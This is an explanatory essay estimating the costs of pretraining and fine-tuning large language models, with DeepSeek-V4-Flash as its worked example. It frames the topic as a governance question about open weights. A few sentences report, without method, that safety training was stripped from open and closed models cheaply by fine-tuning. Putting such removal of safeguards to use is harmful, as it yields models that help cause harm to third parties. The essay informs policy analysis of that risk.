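# The cost of training and of fine-tuning large language models, and what cheap fine-tuning means for governance

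## How a language model is made and what it means to modify one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer sets by training the program on enormous amounts of text. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, can cost very little because it starts from weights that somebody else has already paid for. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced AI, cites a team that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 70-billion-parameter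 model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

The gap matters for governance because some developers publish their weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it and alter it. The worked example throughout is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token of text. DeepSeek released it on April 24, 2026, with a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that gives the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which is most of the information needed to estimate its cost. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) lists a July version with 304 billion parameters, and in September DeepSeek described a successor with 552 billion in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The V4-Flash figures below are for the April release.

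### Tokens, weights and the stages of training

A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one. V4-Flash has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The program passes text through 43 layers, multiplying and adding with each layer's weights, to produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

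Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The developer runs the model over existing text, where the next token is already known, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. DeepSeek did this with 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. For most of the run each batch held 75.5 million tokens, so the weights were adjusted more than 420,000 times. The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, facts and programming languages but only continues text, and may well follow a question with another question.

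Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on prompts paired with good responses. The procedure is nearly the same as in pretraining, but the data are different. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. The developer then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A program can score code by running it. For work that is harder to check, DeepSeek had the model itself grade answers against written criteria.

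DeepSeek's sequence was more elaborate than this outline. It first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning for each. It then merged more than ten of them into one by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. The final model wrote its own answers, and training moved its token probabilities closer to those of the specialists.

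All of these stages adjust the same weights in the same kind of way. The finished file does not store good conduct separately or record which stage set which weight. An outsider who fine-tunes a released model adds another stage to the developer's sequence, using the same tools. This is part of why the safety behaviour that developers install by fine-tuning has proved shallow and cheap to reverse once the weights are available, according to the research summarised in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. DeepSeek published V4-Flash's base model as well as the post-trained one, so an outsider can start from the base model without having to reverse the post-training.

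### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses every weight to process every token. Many recent large models are instead mixtures of experts. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on recombining such models, describes how parts of each layer consist of many parallel blocks, the experts, and how a small component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. The division of labour among the experts emerges in training; nobody assigns one to law or chemistry, as the name might suggest.

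Nearly all of V4-Flash's 284 billion parameters are in its experts, as can be calculated from its published dimensions. Each of the model's 43 layers has 256 routed experts, six of which process any given token, and one shared expert that processes every token. An expert consists of three grids of 4,096 by 2,048 numbers, or about 25 million parameters, so the 257 experts in each of the 43 layers hold roughly 278 billion in total. A single token uses only seven experts per layer, or about 7.6 billion parameters across all layers. The rest of the model, including the parts that relate each token to earlier ones, brings the number of parameters used per token to about 13 billion.

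The compute needed per token depends mainly on the number of active parameters. Each active weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so V4-Flash needs about 26 billion operations to process a token, plus extra work that grows with the length of the text. A dense model with the same total number of parameters would need about 568 billion, before the same kind of extra work. Training takes more operations per token, but that number also scales with the active parameters.

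Whoever runs a mixture of experts normally keeps all the experts in memory, because the next token may go to any of them. The memory needed therefore depends on the model's total number of weights. Hugging Face, which hosts the download, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the base model stores each weight in one byte, which makes a file of around 284 gigabytes. The post-trained version stores expert weights in half a byte each and is a little over half that size. Either file fits on an ordinary external drive, but not in the memory of one 80-gigabyte data-centre chip. Training needs more memory than running the model does, because the software must also store working values for each weight it changes. The public recipe for fine-tuning the full model in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* calls for several machines with eight chips each. A mixture of experts thus takes little computation per token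 for its size, but is still awkward for a hobbyist to load.

### Units of compute

Researchers measure the compute used in a training run by the total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Chips are rented by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) for one hour. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier and larger model from the same company, took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train on 14.8 trillion tokens, a figure that *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats in its comparison of model families. That many GPU-hours is about 58 days on 2,000 chips.

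Converting FLOP to chip time requires the utilization, which is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve during a training run. Utilization is below 100% because chips spend part of any run waiting for data from memory or from one another. A chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP per second that averages 400 trillion has a utilization of 40%. Dividing the FLOP in a run by a chip's average speed gives the chip time, and multiplying that by the rental price gives the cost.

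### Three kinds of access

What a person can change in a model depends on how the developer lets them reach it.

**Downloadable weights** can be changed in any way. DeepSeek released the V4 weights under the MIT License, which lets people use, alter and redistribute them. NVIDIA (2026) published a compressed copy in May. A small group called AutoTrust AI Lab released *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-4E*, which sends each token to four routed experts instead of six and leaves the other weights as they were. The group says this saves about 33% of the compute needed to run the model. That looks too high, because the two dropped experts account for about 2.2 billion of the 13 billion active parameters, or a sixth. The change required no new pretraining and no permission from DeepSeek, though whether it counts as a modification in law is a separate matter. Anyone with the weights can also train them on new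 data of any kind and use the result without review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers cannot recall open-weight models after release, and that people can run them where nobody is monitoring.

**Hosted fine-tuning** lets a customer modify a closed model while the provider keeps the parameters. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes an arrangement in which the customer uploads data and the provider charges once for the tuning and again for each use of the tuned model. According to OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer must supply at least 10 example prompts with the desired responses, and OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples. OpenAI updates the weights on its own machines, tests the tuned model in 13 categories of harmful output, and blocks it if too many answers in a category fail.

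Other providers offer a wider range of changes, though the provider still decides which changes are possible. Google Cloud lets customers apply reinforcement learning to its closed Gemini models, using as few as several dozen prompts and up to 16 of their own scoring functions. This adjusts a small add-on rather than the model's original weights, a technique known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells continued pretraining of Amazon's Nova models, which means further training in text prediction on a large new body of data.

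The provider's checks can fail. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who stripped protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning service, but the altered weights stayed on the provider's machines. A provider can also close the service altogether, whereas a company that has published its weights cannot stop others from fine-tuning them. OpenAI is closing its service. Since May 7, 2026 it has refused fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one, and from January 6, 2027 existing customers will be unable to start new ones. Models that are already fine-tuned will work until OpenAI retires their base models.

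**Plain use through an interface**, either a chat window or a programming interface (API), does not change the weights. The user can give the model instructions, worked examples, documents and connections to other software. These can change the output a great deal, and Google Cloud advises customers to try this approach before they pay for tuning. But the effect lasts only while the instructions are in the model's input, and the provider can filter requests or close an account.

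According to its model card (DeepSeek, 2026), V4-Flash is available through DeepSeek's API, whose customers must accept the company's terms of service, and as downloadable weights under the MIT License. If DeepSeek cut off an API customer for misuse, that customer could download the same model right away.

### The governance question

Training costs limit who can produce a model like V4-Flash, because few organizations can assemble 32 trillion tokens and the chips to process them. But the weight file contains the result of that training, and copying it costs almost nothing. Someone who has the file can change the model's behavior without repeating the pretraining, so the cost of training does not limit who can modify the model.

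Such a person gets a capable model for free. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* that V4-Flash, at its highest reasoning setting, performs comparably on reasoning tasks to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, closed models that OpenAI and Google released in late 2025. It does worse on tests of factual knowledge. The modifier still has to pay for data, skill, the additional training, and hardware large enough to hold the model. The size of those costs, and how much modification that money buys, determine whether a law, a developer or a cloud service can still control who modifies capable models once the weights are public.

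## Estimating the cost of a pretraining run

Outsiders usually have to estimate the cost of a training run themselves, because developers often do not report the compute in a straightforward way, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of more than 3,000 AI models. Estimators usually calculate the number of arithmetic operations from the size of the model and the amount of training text, then price the chip time those operations need. For V4-Flash this gives about $5.6 million, and reasonable changes to the assumptions give anywhere from about $3 million to $14 million. DeepSeek's description of the pretraining gives neither chip-hours nor a dollar figure.

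### From parameters and tokens to compute

The standard approximation is:

**training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the number of operations each active weight takes part in for each token of training text. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, happen in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction. Running the trained model requires the same two operations.

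The other four operations belong to the backward pass, in which the training software works out how to adjust the weights. It starts from the error in the prediction and moves back through the layers. At each grid of weights, it calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, which determines the adjustment. It also calculates how much each input to the grid contributed. Those inputs came from the previous layer, so the calculation for that layer starts from this result. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per weight.

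The forward pass computes y = Wx, where W is an m by n matrix of weights, x is the input and y is the output. The backward pass takes g, the rate at which the error changes with y, and computes the corresponding rates for the weights, gxᵀ, and for the inputs, Wᵀg. Each of the three products takes about mn multiplications and mn additions. For gxᵀ, the additions sum the results over all the tokens in a batch. The total is 6mn, or six operations per weight.

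A formula in *DeepSeek-V4* confirms the count for the forward pass. The paper gives the work of sending one token through one expert as 6hd FLOP. An expert has three grids of weights, each h by d, so this is two operations per weight. The 6 is three grids times two operations, and it matches the 6 in the training formula only by coincidence.

Only active parameters count in both the forward and backward passes. For V4-Flash, the estimate is 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both inputs are consistent with the technical report. Its abstract gives "more than 32T" tokens for both V4 models, but the description of the training set-up gives 32 trillion for V4-Flash and 33 trillion for the larger V4-Pro. Rounding in the 13 billion figure alone could shift the result by about 4% either way. The estimate for V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,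 nearly four times as much.

### From compute to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI newsletter, make the conversion with this equation:

**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour**

The part in brackets is the work one chip does in an hour, since an hour has 3,600 seconds. Denain and Wu estimated costs for two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and assumed that both companies trained on H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 chip for the Chinese market. An H800 has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. They assumed 15–35% utilization in pretraining, lower than Epoch AI's usual assumption because the H800 has slower memory and slower links to other chips than the H100. They used a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

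With 25% utilization and $2 an hour, the calculation for V4-Flash runs as follows:

1. One chip averages 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25, or about 2.47 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
2. In an hour it performs 3,600 times that, about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
3. Dividing 2.5 × 10²⁴ by 8.9 × 10¹⁷ gives about 2.8 million GPU-hours.
4. At $2 an hour, those cost about $5.6 million.

Denain and Wu's ranges give a cost for V4-Flash of between $3.0 million (35% utilization at $1.50) and $14.0 million (15% utilization at $3.00). Both ends are somewhat unlikely, since utilization and price would have to be both favorable or both unfavorable. Denain and Wu treat their limits as 10th and 90th percentiles and draw tens of thousands of random combinations. If utilization and price vary independently, the same approach puts the middle 80% of outcomes between roughly $3.8 million and $11 million, with a median of about $6.5 million.

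DeepSeek's earlier V3 model provides a check on the utilization, because its 2.788 million GPU-hours and 14.8 trillion training tokens are both known. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing this by the GPU time gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, or 33% of the H800's 16-bit peak, which is near the top of Denain and Wu's range. If DeepSeek trained V4-Flash at the same speed per chip, the run took about 2.1 million GPU-hours and would have cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour. The central estimate of 2.8 million hours for V4-Flash is coincidentally close to the published figure for V3, which needed more operations but ran faster than the 25% utilization assumed for V4-Flash.

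The choice of chip is an assumption. DeepSeek does not name the hardware in its description of the pretraining, though it reports testing one component of its software on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. It is also not known to have rented chips at $2 an hour. The $5.6 million is what the chip time would have cost at a typical market rent, not an amount anyone paid, but it is a fair way to compare runs by companies with different arrangements.

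### What the formula leaves out

The factor of 6 covers multiplication by weights but not attention, the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek began training with sequences of about 4,000 tokens, then lengthened them to 16,000, 64,000 and one million. A rough count from V4-Flash's published dimensions suggests that attention adds about 8% to the operations at 4,000 tokens. At one million, it takes about twice as many operations as the weights do, even though DeepSeek compresses earlier text and limits attention to parts of it.

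How much this matters depends on the number of tokens at each length, which the description of the training set-up does not give. Developers usually do most pretraining on short sequences. Even a trillion tokens at the full length, 1/32 of the total, would add only about 7% to the compute. The omitted compute would be much larger for a model that uses ordinary attention on long texts throughout training.

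**Updating the weights.** After each batch, the training software also calculates the size and direction of the adjustments. V4-Flash was trained with Muon, an unusually demanding method that puts most of the grids of weights, including those in every expert, through ten rounds of matrix multiplication per update. Because this happens only once per batch of 75.5 million tokens, it accounts for roughly half a percent of the run's total computation.

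To save memory, DeepSeek discarded some intermediate results during the forward pass and recomputed them in the backward pass. The factor of 6 does not include this recomputation. Utilization accounts for it if it counts only useful work, because a chip that spends time on recomputation then achieves a lower share of its peak. Interruptions lower utilization in the same way. DeepSeek sometimes had to return the model to an earlier state after its errors rose suddenly, and then trained for a while in a more stable mode that took about 20% longer. DeepSeek describes the overall overhead as negligible.

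**Lower-precision arithmetic.** Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits. Denain and Wu use the 16-bit peak unless a developer states that it trained in 8-bit arithmetic, in which case they raise the peak to 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. DeepSeek distributes V4-Flash's base model mostly in 8-bit form, which suggests but doesn't prove that it was trained in 8-bit arithmetic. With the higher peak and the same 25% utilization, the estimate falls to 1.8 million GPU-hours and $3.7 million. The 25% may be too high here, since a chip that calculates faster also spends more of its time waiting for data. V3's average speed is 33% of the 16-bit peak but only 22% of the 8-bit peak.

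The figure of 32 trillion tokens covers only pretraining. Post-training is extra, and its reinforcement learning uses chips much less efficiently. Denain and Wu count post-training as part of a final training run, so their totals for other companies cover more than the $5.6 million does. Experiments before the run and staff salaries are also extra.

### Buying chips instead of renting them

Large developers often own their chips or have private agreements for them, so public rental prices may not reflect what they spend. The most thorough study, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), compared rental costs with an estimate of the hardware owner's costs.

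Cottier and colleagues started with the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking. They counted the value that this equipment loses while the training run uses it as part of the run's cost. They assumed that the value falls by about 28% a year (0.14 orders of magnitude), because newer chips offer more performance for the money. They then added the cost of electricity, which they calculated by multiplying the power each chip draws by the hours, the price of energy and an allowance for cooling and other overheads.

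Suppose a chip, with its share of the server and network, costs $40,000. Under their approximation, it loses about $1.47 of value per hour when new. Epoch AI's later estimate for xAI's Grok 4 provides assumptions for calculating the electricity cost. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts after accounting for other equipment, cooling and typical load. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 10 to 26 cents an hour. At these rates, V4-Flash's 2.8 million GPU-hours would cost an owner $4.4 million to $4.8 million, a little less than renting at $2 an hour.

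The owner must still find the money to buy the equipment. Two thousand such chips would cost $80 million, and training V4-Flash would occupy them for 58 days. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire, and that the training run's share of the hardware's value, plus energy, came to $40 million. The $40 million measures the resources the run consumed, but a company that cannot rent enough chips and has to buy them faces a barrier closer to $800 million.

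Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices were on average about twice as high as those based on depreciation plus energy. They considered the rental estimates too high for most leading developers, which do not pay public rates. For Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimate is $490 million by either method. The two methods probably agree because Epoch AI used a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, which is close to the cost of ownership in the example above, whereas Cottier and colleagues used historical rates from the large cloud platforms.

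Both methods gave similar rates of growth. For models in the top ten for training compute at release, the cost based on depreciation and energy grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The cost based on rental prices grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. The rate rose to about 3 when Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost they had to estimate because Google does not sell them. In 2024, they projected that the largest publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

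The highest known cost has since risen more slowly than that. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of data from Epoch AI, puts the increase since GPT-4 at roughly tenfold as of July 2026, after inflation. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have produced a more than eighteenfold increase. The shortfall may be due to limited disclosure more than to slower growth in spending. Grok 4's cost was above the trend when xAI released it in July 2025, and Epoch AI has not been able to estimate a higher cost for any model since.

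### Estimates for other leading models

When a developer publishes a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, as DeepSeek and Meta do, anyone can apply the formula. For most closed models, Epoch AI estimates compute from other evidence and grades each result by confidence. It estimated GPT-4's compute from the chips used and the length of the run. For Mistral Large, it worked backward from a known training cost and a cloud provider's price list. Its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet spans a ninefold range, from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and is based on Anthropic's remark that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars."

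The table estimates costs for selected models using the assumptions for V4-Flash, which are 25% utilization of an H800-class chip at $2 an hour. The compute estimates for models other than DeepSeek's come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, except for Grok 4's, which comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 summary. The dollar figures put the runs on one scale, but they are not what the developers spent, since the developers used different chips.

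| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Basis of the compute estimate | Cost on V4-Flash's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | parameters and tokens | $5.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | parameters and tokens | $22 million |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | hardware and duration | $47 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | parameters and tokens | $85 million |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | comparison with related models | $340 million |
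| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | hardware, duration and company statements | $1.0 billion |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | company statements | $1.1 billion |

Training V4-Flash took about an eighth as much compute as GPT-4 and a two-hundredth as much as Grok 4. Runs differ so much in size that estimates of a few million dollars for a capable model and hundreds of millions for a leading one can both be right.

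The Grok 4 row is more than twice Epoch AI's own estimate of $490 million, and even the lowest combination of Denain and Wu's assumptions would give $600 million. The difference is in the chip time, which Epoch AI estimates at 246 million H100-hours. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, the chips would have to average 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is very high for a run of this size. If the model was trained in 8-bit arithmetic, the required utilization would fall to about 37% of the peak that Denain and Wu use. Otherwise, the compute estimate is too high or the estimate of hours is too low. Epoch AI warns that both numbers are based on public statements from xAI that are often vague. The evidence supports little more than a rough range of half a billion to a billion dollars.

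Estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, differ by a similar amount depending on the method. Epoch AI estimated the cost of renting the hardware by assuming that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges is around 185 million GPU-hours, which at 25% utilization would mean about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's list gives only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it inferred from the model's scores on standard tests. Epoch AI considered the evidence about the hardware better than the evidence about the compute, so the higher figure deserves more weight.

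When a developer discloses almost nothing, researchers can fall back on inferring training compute from test scores. For each test, Epoch AI fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses it to estimate the compute of the undisclosed model. Its final estimate is the median across tests. When Epoch AI checked the method by hiding the compute of known models one at a time and estimating it from the rest, the average error was a factor of 2.2. The method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2 when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴, presumably because V2 achieved its scores with unusually little compute. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models, which include most of the leading models since late 2024, because their scores also depend on how much computation they use when answering.

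For the closed models of 2026, outsiders therefore have little to go on except the trend. Epoch AI's September summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, and estimates that compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Compute grows faster than cost because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar. A fivefold increase on Grok 4 would put the largest run of mid-2026 at about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Epoch AI's July 2026 overview describes recent leading runs as taking around 10²⁶. These figures differ by a factor of about 25, so any precise training cost quoted for one of these models is a guess within a very wide range.

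### Where estimates go wrong

The largest error in estimating the cost of a mixture-of-experts model comes from using its total parameters instead of its active parameters. For V4-Flash, using 284 billion instead of 13 billion gives 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a cost of $123 million, both 22 times too high. The mistake is easy to make because people usually describe a model's size by its total parameters.

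Assuming that the run achieved the chip's peak speed makes the estimate too low instead. For V4-Flash, it gives 700,000 GPU-hours and $1.4 million, a quarter of the central estimate. Combining the chip's 8-bit peak with a utilization measured against its 16-bit peak is a milder form of the same error, and makes the estimated cost about a third too low.

If a developer doesn't disclose the number of training tokens, a wrong guess makes the cost estimate wrong by the same proportion. For example, assuming that V4-Flash was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, as V3 was, gives a cost of $2.6 million, less than half the estimate from the true count. The count should include every token the model processed, so it can exceed the size of the data set if the developer used some of the data more than once.

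The assumption of about $2 for an H100-hour was sound at the start of 2026, but rental prices have since risen, even though chips usually get cheaper to rent as they age. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) summarises figures from the data company Silicon Data, which show the H100 rising from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August. Another data company, Ornn, found that prices had risen 35% for the H100 since January and 160% for the H200, a version with more memory, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

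There is no single price to substitute, however. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of actual transactions in mid-October, at $2.74, with a median advertised price of $3.53. Providers also charge much less for chips that they can take back at short notice. At the end of November, Together AI's *Pricing* ranged from $2.00 for interruptible use to $3.99 on demand. In early December, *Nebius Aktie unter Druck* (2026) found an even wider gap at Nebius, another cloud company, where interruptible H100s had averaged $1.34 over the previous 30 days against a list price of $4.50.

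| Basis of the H100 price | Price per hour | Cost of 2.8 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius, interruptible, 30-day average | $1.34 | $3.8 million |
| Together AI, interruptible | $2.00 | $5.6 million |
| Transaction index, mid-October | $2.74 | $7.7 million |
| Together AI, reserved for 31–90 days | $3.45 | $9.7 million |
| Median advertised price, mid-October | $3.53 | $9.9 million |
| Together AI, on demand | $3.99 | $11.2 million |
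| Nebius, list price | $4.50 | $12.6 million |

The interruptible prices are a poor guide for pretraining, because a large run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, and losing some of them can halt the rest until the developer restarts from a saved copy. A reservation of one to three months is closer to what V4-Flash would have required. Very large customers negotiate their own terms. In *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, Sen relays a report that SpaceX was offering a cluster of about 50,000 H200s at around $5 an hour each, when Ornn's transaction price for that chip was $6.53.

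The date of the run affects the estimate as much as the type of contract does. DeepSeek released V4-Flash in April 2026, so most of the pretraining must have taken place when an H100 rented for around $2. That price is therefore better for estimating the original cost of the run. Repeating the run now, at autumn prices, would cost $7.7 million at the October transaction price, or nearly $10 million with a short reservation.

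Rising rents also complicate the accounting for owned chips. The depreciation method charges a run for the value its equipment loses, but in 2026 much of this equipment has held its value better than expected. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found rents 9% to 143% above what steady depreciation over six years would imply, as Asianet Newsable also reports. A developer that bought H100s years ago could therefore record a low cost for a training run while giving up nearly $3 an hour that it could have earned by renting them out. Its accounts could be correct and still understate what the chip time was worth.

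Newer chips are faster but also cost more per hour, so they do not necessarily make a run cheaper. Together AI charges $9.29 an hour on demand for a B200, from the NVIDIA generation after the H100. That is 2.3 times its price for an H100, so the B200 makes a run cheaper only if it completes more than 2.3 times as much of the training per hour. Such comparisons should become easier because in December 2026 S&P Global Energy began publishing daily reference prices for four NVIDIA chips, with separate figures for on-demand and interruptible use.

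## Counting what is spent around the final training run

The final training run is the last step in developing a model and usually a small part of the cost. A developer first trains smaller models to compare designs, generates artificial training data, rehearses parts of the run and abandons some models without releasing them. It also pays the people who do this work. The $5.6 million estimate for V4-Flash's pretraining excludes all of these costs. At the three companies with available figures, research computing as a whole cost between four and ten times as much as the final runs.

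### The share of research computing in final runs

Those figures come from Denain and Wu, whose dollar formula the V4-Flash estimate also uses. They compared each company's spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models it released. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their spending to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI had based its figures for OpenAI on press reports of the company's 2024 expenses.

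Companies pay to develop a model some months before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with the models released in the 12 months that began one quarter later. They counted a base model only once if the company also released a fine-tuned version.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share in final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
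| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The implied costs cover all the models a company released in the matching year, so they are not the price of any one model.

MiniMax's share is the least certain. Much of it comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02. MiniMax disclosed so little about this model that Denain and Wu's 90% interval for its cost runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is probably too low, because Denain and Wu could exclude Hailuo's final runs but not the research that led to them. The spending total is also uncertain. A separate Epoch AI breakdown of company finances puts MiniMax's research compute at $142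 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone. If that is right, the twelve-month total was higher than $141 million and the share was lower than 22.6%.

Z.ai's total covers only what it paid to outside computing providers. It also owns and leases some equipment, so its true share may be a little below 12.3%. Reinforcement learning adds uncertainty for both Chinese companies, because chips spend much of that stage generating attempts and achieve low utilization. Denain and Wu give a utilization range of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Moving from the middle of the main text's range to the middle of the appendix's makes the estimated cost of that stage about three times as high.

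None of this is likely to overturn the main finding. Final runs would have to cost more than twice the estimate at MiniMax, and five times the estimate at OpenAI, to reach half of research spending. However, final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the dollars, because experiments lose more chip time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

Cottier and colleagues had earlier assumed a much smaller gap, taking the compute for a model's whole development to be 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. They based this range on evidence about GPT-3, two other models from 2022 and Meta's computing infrastructure. For GPT-4, they estimated a hardware cost of $90 million for the whole development, compared with $40 million for the final run including energy. The estimates differ partly because Cottier and colleagues tried to count the work that led to one model, whereas Denain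 and Wu counted everything a company's researchers ran, including work on unreleased and future models. The lower multiples may be fair for a single model, but a company that wants to keep producing new ones also has to pay for the other work.

DeepSeek has not disclosed what it spent on research for V4. It developed V4-Flash alongside V4-Pro, and the two pretraining runs together cost about $27 million under the assumptions used for V4-Flash. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the other three companies, its total research compute would have cost between about $120 million and $290 million. This estimate rests only on analogy and leaves out post-training, but it suggests that developing the V4 models cost on the order of a hundred million dollars or more.

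### Staff and company-wide spending

Research compute does not include salaries. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research and development staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47–64% and energy 2–6%. Excluding shares granted to employees lowers the staff portion to between about a fifth and a third.

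These percentages depend heavily on guesses about how people spent their time. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named in each model's paper and assumed, for most models, that a typical contributor spent 20% of a full-time job on the model, within a range of 5% to 80%. They estimated that a full-time employee typically cost $330,000 a year. They consider Gemini Ultra, which had the highest staff share, unusual because its paper lists 941 people, compared with 284 for GPT-4, and because Google's own chips cost it less than bought ones would have. They left out the cost of acquiring training data, which could be substantial.

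Company accounts avoid the need to guess how much time staff spent on a model, but they don't separate researchers from other employees. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, out of total expenses of $314 million, according to Epoch AI's breakdown. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff out of $312 million in the first half of that year. Staff made up 25% of MiniMax's combined spending on staff and research compute, and 28% of Z.ai's. Both shares are slightly below the range for the four older models, even though they include salespeople and administrators.

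The largest numbers in public discussion are company-wide computing bills. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Such a bill covers cloud fees, data centres, equipment leases and energy, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* explains. It includes the cost of answering customers' requests as well as building models.

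According to Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, serving paying customers took at most 27% of the $8.95 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, and that the rest went to free public access. That $5.9 billion is about twelve times Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of Grok 4's training run. But Anthropic does not report how much of it went to final training runs, so these figures don't give the cost of any particular model.

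The split also differs between companies and from year to year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, but used a larger share for research in 2024. Applying one company's ratio to another's bill could therefore be badly misleading.

### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covers

The best-known training cost of recent years is the one DeepSeek gave for V3, the predecessor of V4. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company priced its GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2:

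| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments "on architectures, algorithms, or data". As a bill for chip time, it also excludes salaries and hardware purchases. Post-training cost only $10,000 partly because V3 learned reasoning from examples that DeepSeek's R1 models wrote. The table does not include the cost of training those models.

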